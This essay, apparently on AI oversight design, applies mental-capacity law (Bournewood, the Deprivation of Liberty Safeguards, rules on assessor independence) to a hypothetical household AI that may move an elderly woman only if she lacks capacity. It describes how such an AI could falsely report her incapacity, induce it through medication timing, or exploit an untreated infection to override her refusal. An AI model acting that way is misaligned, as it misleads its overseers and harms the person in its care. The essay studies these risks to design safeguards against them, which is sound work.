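# Separating capacity assessment from the authority to override in AI system design

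## Capacity, override and incapacity caused by the one who overrides

In many Western countries, the law presumes that adults can make their own decisions, for instance about medical treatment or where to live, and leaves them free to decide badly. The presumption no longer holds when dementia, delirium, severe mental illness or some other impairment leaves a person without decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made. Somebody else may then decide, and may even override the person, which means imposing a choice against, or without, that person's own decision.

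A designer can give the same rule to an AI that looks after someone's welfare, forbidding it to override anyone who has capacity, even when it rates another option above the one the person has chosen. But if the same AI also judges capacity, it has a reason to report incapacity falsely or to bring it about, since either would lift the prohibition. Doctors who want to treat a patient and families who want a parent in a home face the same temptation, so medicine and law give assessment, authorisation and action to different people, among them independent assessors, second doctors and courts. AI designers can copy this arrangement, with people or other AI systems in the separate roles.

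### Ruth and the household AI

In an invented case, Ruth is 78 and refuses to move from her home to a care facility. A household AI manages her medicine schedule, the information she receives and her contact with other people. It also scores her options by how well she is likely to do under each, and the facility scores higher. The AI may move her only if she lacks the capacity to make this decision.

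The actor here is the AI system that manages the person's welfare and would propose or carry out the override. The assessor is whoever determines whether the person has capacity. The AI need not be malicious or its score wrong, and Ruth may well be safer in the facility. Her refusal still stands as long as she has capacity, so her capacity is the only thing that prevents the AI from achieving the higher score.

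### The four abilities

Legal tests of capacity vary, but most assess the four abilities set out in *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007): understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice.

Understanding means grasping the main facts. For Ruth, these are what the facility offers, what help she could have at home, and what might happen to her in either place. An assessor would ask her to explain them in her own words. Appreciation means accepting that the facts apply to her. A person can understand the facts without appreciating them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, a confused elderly woman can repeat her surgeons' warning that her gangrenous feet may kill her, yet talks about what she will do once they have healed. Reasoning means comparing the options and giving reasons for the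 choice. The assessor judges how Ruth reaches her decision, and Appelbaum adds that patients have a right to make decisions other people find unreasonable. Expressing a choice is the simplest of the four. Ruth must make her decision known, by speech or other means, and constant reversals caused by illness count against her.

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, has a similar list of abilities, with retention in place of appreciation. A person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. Retaining it for a short time can be enough. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her have failed.

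None of these is the ability to cope alone. For *Assessing Older Adults’ Decision-Making Capacity for Independent Living*, Usher and Stapleton (2022) ran focus groups with 52 occupational therapists in Ireland. One therapist pointed out that people who cannot manage their medication may still be able to decide who should help them with it. Ruth's use of an AI to manage her medicines therefore does not prove that she cannot choose where to live.

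### One decision, at one time

Capacity is specific to a decision and a time. Ruth might be unable to follow the terms of a complicated loan but able to say where she wants to live. Medication can leave a person drowsy or confused, and the same person may be capable between doses. Sometimes the change takes minutes. According to *High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting*, an article on ambulance care, if a patient has capacity after coming round from low blood sugar with a crew's glucose treatment, the crew must respect a refusal of further treatment, even if the capacity may not last.

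Doctors adopted this narrow idea of capacity partly to protect people. Under the older, global idea, a person could lose control over everything after one finding of incapacity. But under the narrow idea, even a brief loss of capacity counts as incapacity. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a temporary impairment counts just as a permanent one does.

Further duties prevent temporary confusion from determining where someone lives. Anyone deciding for a person under the statute must consider whether she is likely to regain capacity, and when. Appelbaum advises doctors, where time allows, to evaluate a patient at least twice, at different times, before finding incapacity. The household AI's rule, as stated, contains no such duty, so if Ruth lacks capacity on Tuesday afternoon, it permits the move then.

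### What a finding of incapacity changes

Schwan, in *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters*, compares two cancer patients, Jill and Jack, who both choose chemotherapy that could prolong life by up to two years over palliative care and about six more months of life. Jill understands what she is choosing. Jack has a cognitive impairment and understands neither the difference in time nor the suffering that chemotherapy would bring. Although both have made a decision, only Jill's settles what her doctors should do, and someone else has to decide for Jack.

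That someone is a substitute decision-maker, usually a relative or a person the patient named in advance, who often has to follow the patient's known wishes. All authority over the decision passes to the substitute, even though the patient's decision-making abilities come in degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, practice needs a yes-or-no verdict because people must know who has the final say. Ruth's refusal therefore binds the AI completely if she is just above the cut-off and not at all if she is just below it. If she is near the cut-off, the actor gains a great deal from a slight decline in her abilities or a slight exaggeration in a report.

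Appelbaum reports that, in practice, assessors set a higher threshold for capacity when a decision could have more serious consequences. Critics object that higher stakes do not reduce a person's abilities. Whoever is right, the practice carries a risk for Ruth, because an AI that estimates the danger at home also helps set the standard she has to meet.

A finding of incapacity is not enough to justify an override. A person's current wishes still matter to how well her life goes, treatment may fail without her cooperation, and coercion can destroy trust that carers will need later. Moving Ruth could be a mistake even if she lacks capacity.

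### Can a test of capacity ignore values?

Assessors are meant to examine how a person decides without judging the decision itself. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an unwise decision does not by itself show incapacity. Hass (2022) argues in *The values and rules of capacity assessments* that no assessor can fully follow this rule. On Hass's account, setting a patient's values aside is already a value judgement, and it sometimes harms the patient, as when someone with severe lifelong depression refuses treatment for an early and treatable cancer. Hass would prefer a test that is openly biased against serious mistakes about one's own good. Many theorists think such a test is unsafe because it would let the majority's idea of harm be imposed on people with unusual values.

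The critics have the stronger argument in Ruth's case. If the content of her choice counted, the AI's score would count toward the finding of capacity, and the worse the AI rated her decision, the less capable she would appear. The therapists in Usher and Stapleton's groups reported a similar pattern among their human colleagues, who generally assumed capacity in older people who went along with their care plan and questioned it in those who refused. These are the recollections of one profession in one country, but they fit Ruth's situation, since nobody would be assessing her if she had agreed to go.

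### Three ways to profit from the rule

An actor that may override only without capacity can gain from that rule by false finding, by induced incapacity or by exploited incapacity.

A false finding is a report of incapacity about a person who has capacity. Ruth tells the AI that she knows she might fall with nobody there to help, and that she would rather take that risk than leave. The AI reports that she cannot weigh the danger of falling. It has invented no facts, but the report is false because Ruth has weighed the danger, even though she gives it less weight than it has in the AI's score.

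*CC v KK & STCC* (2012), a case summary from 39 Essex Chambers, describes a real case much like this. KK, an 82-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and vascular dementia, wanted to leave a nursing home and return to her bungalow. The independent psychiatrist and all the professionals involved concluded that she lacked capacity to decide this. The judge, Mr Justice Baker, heard her evidence in person and disagreed. She knew that she would need carers four times a day, and she had faced the possibility of dying on the floor after a fall. He warned against the "protection imperative", a pull towards the safer outcome that can unintentionally bias an assessment.

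He also criticised the local authority for not setting out the full package of support that KK might have at home. He held that this omission had undermined the experts' assessment, because they had tested her ability to weigh an option that nobody had properly described to her. The same thing could happen to Ruth, whose information passes through the household AI. Even an honest assessor would reach a false finding if Ruth had never heard about the help available to her.

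Honest assessors also disagree often, so a false finding could often pass for an ordinary difference of opinion. Appelbaum cites a study in which five physicians rated videotaped assessments and agreed barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). Giving physicians specific legal standards raised kappa to 0.46, still well short of complete agreement.

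Induced incapacity is real incapacity that the actor caused. Suppose the AI can arrange Ruth's care in two ways, both defensible on paper, and it chooses the one that will leave her confused during the week of her assessment. The assessor finds that she cannot follow the conversation and correctly reports that she lacks capacity.

*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to AI companions. It borrows the term "pathogenic vulnerability" from earlier philosophers, meaning exposure to harm that a protective measure itself creates or worsens. Its example is a system that was designed to comfort people but deepens their dependency. Induced incapacity is narrower, because it covers only cases where a person loses the ability to decide and the party that caused the loss gains authority through it.

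Exploited incapacity is real incapacity that the actor did not cause but uses, or fails to remedy, because it permits an override. Suppose Ruth has refused to move, and then catches an infection that leaves her badly confused for some days. The AI did not cause the infection, and a doctor could treat it. The AI notices the signs but requests a capacity assessment instead of calling the doctor. Ruth fails the assessment, and the AI proposes the move. With treatment, she would have recovered and refused again.

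The difficulty is establishing why the AI delayed calling the doctor. If it missed the infection, it failed Ruth without exploiting her. Whether it exploited her depends on whether it would have called the doctor if her incapacity had given it no new power, which an observer cannot tell from the delay alone.

Good clinical practice, by contrast, is to try to restore capacity. Appelbaum writes that, unless the matter is urgent, a doctor who finds incapacity should look for causes such as fever or sedation and remedy them before turning to a substitute decision-maker. *Shades of grey*, an article on capacity in alcohol-related brain damage, similarly advises delaying its example patient's assessment until his acute medical problems have been treated, and looking for causes of delirium, such as infection.

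Opportunities for exploitation are common. In a study Appelbaum cites, researchers estimated that as many as 48% of 302 medical inpatients with acute conditions lacked the competence to consent to treatment, most often patients with neurologic or infectious disease. The clinical team had noticed the problem in only about a quarter of these patients. Hospital patients are sicker than most people at home, so the figure is weak evidence of how often Ruth would lack capacity. But the study suggests that an actor watching her constantly could notice a lapse everyone else had missed, and could exploit it instead of treating it.

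### The four powers

Moving Ruth against her will involves four powers, which a design can join in one system or split among several:

- Finding: establishing whether she lacks capacity for this decision. This is the assessor's power.
- Authorising: deciding, once there is a finding of incapacity, whether the override may go ahead. Whoever holds this power is the authoriser.
- Acting: managing her welfare from day to day, and proposing or carrying out the move.
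- Reviewing: examining a finding or an authorisation again, with the power to reverse it.

In Turkish guardianship cases, a board of three specialists, in forensic medicine, psychiatry and neurology, assesses the person's capacity and makes a recommendation, but a court makes the decision. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on anonymised summaries of 234 such cases. The most accurate, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, matched the board's recommendation in 86.3% of cases. Always choosing the most common category would have matched it in 65.8%. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

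Three years earlier, MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision-making capacity*, expected AI to screen patients and assist doctors, but thought it unlikely to replace human evaluators soon. An AI assessor for Ruth now looks feasible, though the Turkish boards judge whether a person needs a guardian, which is a broader question than whether she has capacity for one decision. Ruth's assessor might also lack summaries like those the models received, each prepared by two forensic specialists from the complete case file. If the household AI wrote the summary instead, the actor would be choosing the assessor's evidence.

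In everyday care, one person often holds several of the powers. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a carer who takes reasonable steps to establish whether someone lacks capacity, and reasonably believes that the person does and that an act is in the person's best interests, may carry out the act with the same legal protection as if the person had consented. Appelbaum defends leaving most findings to doctors on practical grounds, because sending every suspected case of incapacity to a judge would probably bring medicine and the courts to a halt. The law reserves stronger safeguards for more serious steps, such as depriving a person of liberty.

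A designer who took Ruth's refusal seriously might have a separate assessor judge her capacity, a human authorise any override and a court handle review. The household AI would still carry out the override and control Ruth's medicine schedule, information and contacts, so it would continue to affect her condition when she is assessed. The question for any such design is which of the three abuses the split prevents: false finding, induced incapacity or exploited incapacity.

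## How medicine and law divide the finding, the decision and the review

### One hospital with all the powers

For three months in 1997, an English hospital kept H.L., an autistic man in his late forties who could not speak and lacked the capacity to consent to treatment. The hospital itself decided that he needed to be there, approved his stay and ran his daily life, and no outsider could properly examine its reasons. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Case of H.L. v. the United Kingdom* (2004) that this arrangement had violated his right to liberty.

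In 1994, after H.L. had lived in Bournewood Hospital for over thirty years, the hospital placed him with paid carers, Mr and Mrs E., on a trial basis. It remained responsible for his treatment. On 22 July 1997, at a day centre, he began punching his head and banging it against a wall. The staff could not reach his carers. A local doctor gave him a sedative, but he was still agitated when he arrived at the hospital, where a psychiatrist judged that he needed inpatient treatment.

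Dr M., the consultant who had looked after H.L. since 1977, considered detaining him under the Mental Health Act 1983, which governs compulsory psychiatric care in England and Wales. She decided against it because he was "quite compliant" and had not tried to run away. He therefore became an "informal patient", without the procedures that protect formally detained patients. Dr M. later confirmed that she would have detained him if he had resisted.

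She and her colleagues now controlled H.L.'s treatment, his visitors and the date of his discharge. The day after he arrived, she wrote to his carers that visits would be unwise because he might expect to go home with them. In August she told them that his stay had no time limit. In September she recommended weekly visits, but by then the carers were taking legal advice, and they did not see him until 2 November.

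H.L.'s position improved once the hospital formally detained him. On 29 October the Court of Appeal indicated that his legal challenge would succeed, and the hospital turned to its statutory powers the same day. Two doctors certified that he needed detention for treatment. He could now apply to a tribunal, and his lawyers obtained legal aid for an independent psychiatric report. On 27 November two Cambridge psychiatrists recommended his discharge, and on 5 December he went home. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the outside opinion mattered. The hospital's own team had also concluded that he was settled enough to leave, and an outside psychiatrist the carers consulted in August had recommended further assessment in hospital.

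The European court objected that the clinicians had taken full control of H.L.'s liberty and treatment "solely on the basis of their own clinical assessments", which they made when they saw fit. It did not question their good faith, but safeguards exist to protect people from honest misjudgements too. No rule set out who could propose an admission like his, on what evidence, for what purpose or for how long. Nobody was required to keep checking whether he still needed to be there, and no rule gave him a representative who could object on his behalf.

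The court found that the weak review was a second violation. English judges could intervene only if the hospital's decision was unreasonable, and they defined unreasonableness so narrowly that they could not examine whether the doctors were right. A reviewer for Ruth would be just as ineffective if they could check whether the assessor had followed the procedure but not whether Ruth had capacity.

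Nobody falsified or caused H.L.'s incapacity, which was lifelong. But the hospital had some influence over whether the formal safeguards would start, because they depended on whether he resisted. The sedative at the day centre had not calmed him, but staff on the ward sedated him regularly, and Lord Steyn, who heard the case in the House of Lords, wrote that this kept him "tractable". Dr M. said that H.L. had accepted his new surroundings well and had never shown a wish to leave. Even on the most charitable interpretation, a hospital could keep a patient outside the safeguards by keeping him calm.

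Formal procedures are also burdensome, which helps to explain why the hospital and the government resisted them. The Mental Health Act Commission, then the watchdog for detained patients, surveyed hospitals and nursing homes after the Court of Appeal's ruling. It estimated that treating everyone in H.L.'s position as detained would add 22,000 detained patients on any one day and 48,000 compulsory admissions a year.

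### Who holds each power

Other legal procedures divide the powers that were combined in Bournewood. The table shows who holds each power in five procedures, one of which is not yet in force.

| Procedure | Finding | Authorising | Acting | Reviewing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detention in a psychiatric hospital (England) | Two doctors | An approved mental health professional, who applies, and the hospital's managers, who accept | The ward team | A tribunal, or the hospital's managers |
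| Psychiatric treatment without consent (England) | A second opinion appointed doctor | The same doctor | The clinician in charge | The health regulator |
| Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards | At least two assessors | The local authority | The care home or hospital | The local authority and the Court of Protection |
| Liberty Protection Safeguards (not in force) | Assessors of capacity, medical condition and necessity | A local authority or health body | Whoever provides the care | A reviewer before authorisation, and the Court of Protection afterwards |
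| Guardianship | A judge, on medical evidence | The judge | The guardian | The court |

### Two doctors and an approved professional

The formal detention that Dr M. avoided in July 1997 starts with two doctors, who each examine the patient and write a recommendation. One must be an officially approved specialist in mental disorder, and one should already know the patient where practicable. They may examine the patient together, so both recommendations can be based on a single conversation.

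Detention requires an application to the hospital as well as the two doctors' recommendations. The applicant is usually an approved mental health professional, most often a social worker with extra training. The patient's nearest relative can also apply, but rarely does. The professional interviews the patient and considers whether hospital is the most appropriate way to provide the care, given the available alternatives. A professional who thinks support at home would be enough can decline to apply, even if both doctors have recommended detention. This adds more than a third doctor would, because the professional answers a different question from the doctors.

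The hospital's managers then accept the application, and the ward team takes over. Detention for assessment can last up to 28 days and detention for treatment up to six months at first. During that time the patient can ask a tribunal for discharge, as H.L.'s lawyers did.

A designer who copied this procedure for Ruth would have to change what the doctors look for. They certify that a mental disorder is serious enough to justify detention, and they can do so even if the patient has capacity and refuses. Ruth's rule is stricter because it makes her refusal final if she has capacity.

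The Mental Health Act 2025 amends the procedure, but most of its changes have not taken effect, so the two-doctor rule still stands. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources*, a page maintained by a specialist barrister, the provisions that began on 18 February 2026 cover transfers to hospital from other forms of detention and restrictions on some conditionally discharged patients. The government had set no timetable for the rest. Mental Health Law Online's *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2026* (2026) lists two more sections that took effect on 6 April, on private care providers' human rights duties and on the duty to notify incidents. The reforms still to come include a higher threshold for detention, which will require evidence of possible serious harm. In guidance for its practitioners, Camden Council expects no substantial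 changes before 2027 and tells them to keep working under the 1983 Act.

### New York lets a nurse practitioner sign

New York State has relaxed a similar rule. A hospital there could traditionally admit someone against their will on the certificates of two physicians and an application from a relative, an official or another qualified person. A physician on the hospital's psychiatric staff then had to examine the patient and agree. Since 7 August 2025, a psychiatric nurse practitioner (a nurse with graduate training who can diagnose mental illness and prescribe for it) has been able to supply one of the certificates, but the other must still come from a physician.

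The case for the change is mainly practical. Psychiatrists are scarce, especially in rural areas and at night, and a very ill person may have to wait in an emergency department for a second signature. Nurse practitioners already diagnose patients and manage medication, and one who sees a patient every month may know more about that patient than a physician who examines them once.

Opponents can reply that detention is more serious than a prescription and that the second certificate is meant to make it difficult. Physicians have longer training, including in the physical illnesses that can look like psychiatric ones. A nurse practitioner who works under the first signatory may also hesitate to contradict them. If certificates become easier to obtain, hospitals may detain more people, including some they would otherwise have treated with consent.

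Whether a nurse practitioner should be able to sign the second certificate depends largely on which mistakes it should catch. A nurse practitioner who knows the patient's ordinary behaviour might notice that a physician has mistaken a lifelong eccentricity for illness. Medical training would matter more in Ruth's case, because an untreated infection could be the sole cause of her confusion. The change keeps one physician's certificate and the hospital's own examination, either of which might still reveal a physical cause. But neither profession's certificate has to state who or what caused the patient's condition.

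### The second opinion appointed doctor

Detention does not settle which treatments a patient must accept. In England, the clinician in charge can give a detained patient medication for mental disorder without consent for three months. After that, if the patient refuses or cannot consent, the clinician needs a certificate from a second opinion appointed doctor. The Care Quality Commission, the health and care regulator, chooses this doctor, so the hospital cannot pick a sympathetic colleague. The doctor examines the patient and consults two people involved in the treatment: a nurse and someone who is neither a nurse nor a doctor. The clinician must later report to the regulator on the treatment and the patient's condition, and the regulator can withdraw the certificate.

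For most medication, the certificate can override a refusal by a patient who has capacity. Electroconvulsive therapy, which passes a current through the brain to cause a brief seizure, has a stricter rule that closely resembles Ruth's. Outside urgent cases, a refusal by a patient with capacity is final. If the patient lacks capacity, the second doctor may certify the treatment as appropriate unless it conflicts with a valid refusal the patient made in advance.

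Here the second doctor, an outsider, both finds incapacity and authorises the override. This is reasonable if the main worry is the treating clinician's judgement, since the second doctor gains nothing from the treatment. It offers less protection against the clinician's influence on the patient. By the time the second doctor arrives, the patient may have spent weeks on drugs and doses the clinician chose. If those drugs have made the patient too drowsy to follow an explanation of electroconvulsive therapy, the second doctor will correctly find incapacity. A careful doctor would ask about the drugs and might return after a change of dose. But the certificate covers the patient's present capacity and the suitability of the treatment, so a doctor can complete it truthfully without establishing why the patient is drowsy.

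### The Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards

Parliament introduced the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards in response to H.L.'s case. They cover adults in hospitals and care homes in England and Wales who lack the capacity to consent to arrangements that deprive them of their liberty. If Ruth lacked capacity and the facility intended to keep her under close supervision against her wishes, it would probably have to use this procedure. The safeguards would govern her confinement there, while the earlier question of whether the facility is the right place for her to live falls under the ordinary rules of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*.

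The facility must ask the local authority for permission, and the authority sends at least two assessors. A doctor establishes whether the person has a mental disorder. A best interests assessor, often a social worker, considers whether the confinement is necessary, proportionate to the risk and in the person's interests. One of the assessors must also establish that the person lacks capacity to decide about the arrangements. Nobody may do both the mental health and the best interests assessments. The local authority can authorise the confinement only if all the requirements are met, and for a year at most.

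The person also gets a representative, often a relative, and access to the Court of Protection, which hears disputes about people who may lack capacity. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights stresses in a letter to the health secretary, *Supreme Court judgment on the meaning of "deprivation of liberty"* (2026), that these safeguards apply only if the arrangements count as a deprivation of liberty. In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court narrowed the definition, so fewer people will receive the safeguards.

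Rules now address almost every gap that the European court identified in H.L.'s treatment. They provide for a formal application, a fixed set of assessments, a time limit and someone who can object. One weakness of the old arrangement remains. The care home or hospital normally starts the process, so a home that does not recognise that it is depriving someone of liberty may never apply. Relatives and visiting professionals can raise concerns, but only if they see enough of the person's life to suspect a problem.

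The procedure is also slow. When the government announced plans to replace it, in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Improved safeguarding and protections for vulnerable people* (2025), the backlog was 123,790 people. The separation does little for them, because the home keeps them under the same restrictions while the application waits. The department also described a woman with advanced dementia who cannot walk, talk or chew. Every year, a GP asks her questions that she shows no sign of hearing, and her family has to watch. Her assessors are independent, but another visit is very unlikely to change the finding. Their time would be better spent on a case like Ruth's, where an honest assessor could reach either conclusion.

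### The planned Liberty Protection Safeguards

Parliament passed a replacement, the Liberty Protection Safeguards, in 2019, but governments have repeatedly postponed it. Draft forms from 2022, listed by Mental Capacity Law and Policy, show the intended sequence. Separate assessments would cover the person's capacity, their medical condition, and whether the arrangements are necessary and proportionate. A reviewer would check the results before anyone authorised the arrangements, so the review would not depend on the person or a relative challenging them afterwards. If the person appeared to object to living or receiving care there, the reviewer would have to be a specially trained approved mental capacity professional.

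This early review is an improvement for people who cannot organise a challenge. But for a patient in a National Health Service hospital, the organisation that runs the hospital would generally also authorise the detention. The present safeguards keep these two powers apart. The scheme would rely on the reviewer, who must not be involved in the person's daily care, to compensate for combining them.

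The scheme would also let authorities reuse existing assessments, or rely on one for more than a year. This would be a kindness to the woman with advanced dementia, but it is risky for someone whose capacity comes and goes. If Ruth's only assessment took place during her infection, authorities might still be using the finding after she had recovered.

The government promised a public consultation on the scheme in the first half of 2026, but it seems not to have taken place. Official guidance followed the Supreme Court's June ruling in the case brought by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland (AGNI), but a practitioner writing in the British Institute of Human Rights' *AGNI* pointed out that the guidance did not mention the consultation. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI resources* (2026), which covers developments up to September, does not list one either. Mondaq's *The Government's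 AGNI Response* (2026), a law firm's summary of the care minister's reply to the parliamentary committee, reports that the government had announced no plans for legislative reform in response to the ruling. The existing safeguards remain in use, and in November the government published its annual figures on them in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, England* (2026).

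### Guardianship by a court

In guardianship cases, a judge makes the finding. Procedures differ between countries, but typically someone applies, one or more doctors report on the person's abilities, and the court decides whether to appoint a guardian. The applicant is often a relative who hopes to become the guardian, and so may gain power from a finding of incapacity. The court is there to prevent the applicant from deciding alone.

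A judge can reject the medical evidence, as Mr Justice Baker did after hearing from KK in person. The value of the judge's review depends heavily on whether the judge hears from the person at all. A court that simply adopted its experts' recommendation would keep the roles separate but lose most of the benefit of separating them.

The separation may also be brief, because a guardian with wide powers can make many decisions over many years after a single finding, without a new assessment for each. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* has safeguards against this. The Court of Protection should preferably make the particular decision itself, and if it appoints a deputy to make decisions, it should keep the deputy's powers as narrow and short-lived as it reasonably can. A deputy also has no authority over a decision if the deputy knows, or has good reason to believe, that the person has the capacity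 to make it. But if the person regains capacity, the deputy will be the first to notice in daily life, and loses power by acknowledging it. An AI with a standing authorisation to manage Ruth's affairs would be in the same position.

### The abuses these rules were built to stop

The two-doctor rule goes back to the nineteenth century, when the public feared that greedy relatives and obliging doctors were locking sane people in asylums. It was meant to prevent false findings, whether mistaken or corrupt. New York's nurse practitioners take over part of this task. The approved professional instead guards against unnecessary detention when the diagnosis is right.

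The second opinion appointed doctor is a check on a clinician who has grown too sure of a treatment. When the treatment is electroconvulsive therapy, the second doctor also protects the patient from a false finding of incapacity. Guardianship courts protect against false claims of incapacity by applicants who want control of a relative's life or money.

The Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards address the failure at Bournewood, where the patient did lack capacity but nobody outside the hospital had to approve his detention. The Liberty Protection Safeguards have the same purpose but aim for less paperwork. Both schemes can also expose a false finding of incapacity, because someone must make a new assessment or check an earlier one.

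None of these procedures has a general rule that the person seeking the override must not have caused the incapacity. An assessor may well ask about the cause, and Appelbaum describes treating whatever is reversible as good practice. The government's guidance on the June ruling, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), comes closer than most to such a rule. In it, the Department of Health and Social Care tells staff to look out for sedating medication that could affect a person's ability to express wishes, and treats sedation to manage behaviour as a possible sign of objection if it weakens the ability to object. This would have been relevant to H.L. on his ward. But the guidance is about whether someone is objecting to confinement, and it does not invalidate a finding of incapacity when the carer's own medication caused the incapacity.

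The law pays slightly more attention to exploited incapacity, because it requires people to help the person decide and to consider whether she will recover. Those duties work only if somebody with the power to delay the override learns that the condition is treatable. In Ruth's home, the household AI would be the first to know about the infection, and the assessors would depend on it for her recent history. If the AI had caused her confusion, two doctors, a best interests assessor and a judge could each examine her carefully and correctly agree that she lacked capacity, without discovering the cause.

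## What makes an assessor independent, and how often review changes the result

An assessor is independent when nothing except the correctness of a verdict makes the assessor agree with another. Ties between assessors can make their verdicts match, as can relying on the same information or having the same flaws. For example, if a consultant asks a junior doctor on the same ward to sign a second certificate, the junior may sign because the consultant is right, or because it is unpleasant to contradict one's boss. The second certificate may therefore not add a second opinion.

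### Ties that disqualify an assessor in England

Under English law, an assessor's independence depends mainly on whether they have certain ties. *The Mental Health (Conflicts of Interest) (England) Regulations 2008* apply to the two doctors who recommend a patient's detention and the approved mental health professional who applies for it. All three count as assessors, and none may sign if they have any of the ties in the table.

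| Tie | What disqualifies an assessor | A similar tie in Ruth's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial | A financial interest in the outcome; for a private hospital, both doctors being on its staff | The assessor's developer earns a fee when a client moves into the facility |
| Business | Close involvement in the same venture as the patient or another assessor, for instance as a partner, director or major shareholder | The companies behind the household AI and the assessor are business partners |
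| Professional | Directing or employing the patient or another assessor; being in the same clinical team as the patient, or as both other assessors | The household AI writes the assessor's instructions |
| Personal | Being a relative, spouse, former spouse or live-in partner of the patient or another assessor | Ruth's daughter carries out the assessment |

The regulations also cover ties to the applicant. When the patient's nearest relative applies for the detention, a doctor who is that relative's close family member, business partner, employer or employee may not recommend it. In Ruth's case, the household AI is in effect the applicant. An assessor might be independent of the other assessors and still depend on the AI that proposes to move Ruth.

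A doctor who directs another assessor's work may not sign alongside them. A similar rule in New York would prevent a physician and a nurse practitioner who works under that physician from supplying the two certificates. The English rule about teams is weaker because it applies only if all three assessors belong to the same team, so two colleagues who work together every day may both sign. All three may come from one team in an emergency where waiting would involve a serious risk, but the other bans still apply.

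The regulations do not cover shared information. Suppose two AI assessors from unrelated companies both judge Ruth from a diary that the household AI keeps. The assessors have none of the ties in the table, but if the diary leaves out a week of good days, both may make the same false finding.

### American courts accept insiders

In three cases between 1979 and 1990, the US Supreme Court allowed an institution's own staff to make the decision, on certain conditions.

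Parham v. J.R. (1979) was about children whose parents, or the state as their guardian, wanted to place them in Georgia's mental hospitals. The U.S. Supreme Court held that someone neutral had to determine whether a child needed to be admitted. They had to investigate the child's background using all available sources, interview the child, and have the authority to refuse admission. After admission, similarly independent reviews had to take place periodically. A staff physician could be the neutral assessor if "free to evaluate independently" the child's condition and need for treatment.

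The justices doubted that a formal hearing would protect children better. They cited studies in which commitment hearings averaged 3.8 or 9.2 minutes, and they worried that hearings would take psychiatrists away from their patients. According to some briefs, hospitals might press their staff to admit children who did not need care. The Court found no evidence of this in Georgia and left judges to deal with any such cases individually.

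The Court required more in *Vitek v. Jones* (1980). Nebraska had moved a convicted robber from prison to a mental hospital under a law that required only a finding by a physician or psychologist the prison authorities had designated. The justices ruled that a prisoner facing such a transfer must receive written notice, a hearing, the evidence against him and written reasons. He must normally be able to call and question witnesses. He must also have a qualified helper, not necessarily a lawyer, who is free to act only in his interest. The decision-maker must be independent but may work for the prison or the hospital.

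In Washington v. Harper (1990), a prisoner objected to a state policy that let prison doctors give him antipsychotic drugs against his will. The policy required that he have a mental disorder that made him gravely disabled or likely to cause serious harm, but it did not require a finding of incapacity. A psychiatrist, a psychologist and a prison official decided, and the psychiatrist had to be in the majority. None of them could be treating or diagnosing him at the time. He could attend the hearing, question staff, get help from a lay adviser and appeal. The Supreme Court upheld the policy by six votes to three.

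Justice Stevens, dissenting, objected that the committee members were reviewing colleagues who would regularly review them. The policy also barred the treating psychiatrist from the first committee but not from the later one that approved long-term medication. Harper's psychiatrist, Dr Petrich, recommended forced medication in October 1982, and a committee approved seven days of it in November. In December Dr Petrich replaced the psychiatrist on the committee and voted for the long-term medication that he then prescribed. The state later changed the policy to prevent this.

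One of Harper's protections is relevant to induced incapacity. Staff had to give him at least 24 hours' notice of the hearing and could not medicate him during that time, which limited their influence on his condition when the committee saw him. But one day may be too short, since the effects of one long-acting antipsychotic injection can last four to six weeks, as Stevens noted.

Both countries' rules allow colleagues to judge each other's work. The American conditions also specify what the assessor must be able to do, which the English list does not. A stranger who reads only the household AI's summary would pass the English test but fail the one in Parham, which requires an interview and other sources. In Ruth's case, a designer would want both kinds of rule.

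### Experts lean towards the side that hires them

An assessor with no disqualifying tie still knows who asked for the assessment. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. The researchers paid them all to review the same offenders' files, but led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts then scored each offender on two widely used risk-assessment instruments.

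Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had hired them. The largest effect was d = 0.85, meaning the two groups' average scores were 0.85 standard deviations apart. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average expert on the prosecution side would have rated the offender as riskier than about 80% of the experts on the defence side did.

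This was the largest effect, and the researchers attribute the bias to only some of the experts. Scoring an offender's risk also differs from judging capacity. But the risk instruments have set scoring rules, and an assessor deciding whether Ruth can weigh the danger of a fall has more freedom, so the bias could well be larger in capacity assessments. A ban on financial interests in the outcome would probably not prevent it, since an expert can receive the same fee whatever the score.

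It therefore matters who commissions Ruth's assessment. If the household AI selects the assessor and explains why she ought to move, even a conscientious assessor may lean towards finding that she lacks capacity. England's regulator reduces this risk by choosing the second opinion appointed doctor itself. A designer could also schedule some assessments at random and not tell the assessor whether each request came from the AI, Ruth's family or the schedule.

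### How often second doctors and tribunals change a decision

According to the Care Quality Commission's *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2024/25* (2026), second opinion appointed doctors in England completed 10,851 reviews with a recorded outcome that year. They endorsed 79% of treatment plans unchanged, changed 17% slightly and 3% significantly, and issued no certificate in 2% of cases (figures are rounded).

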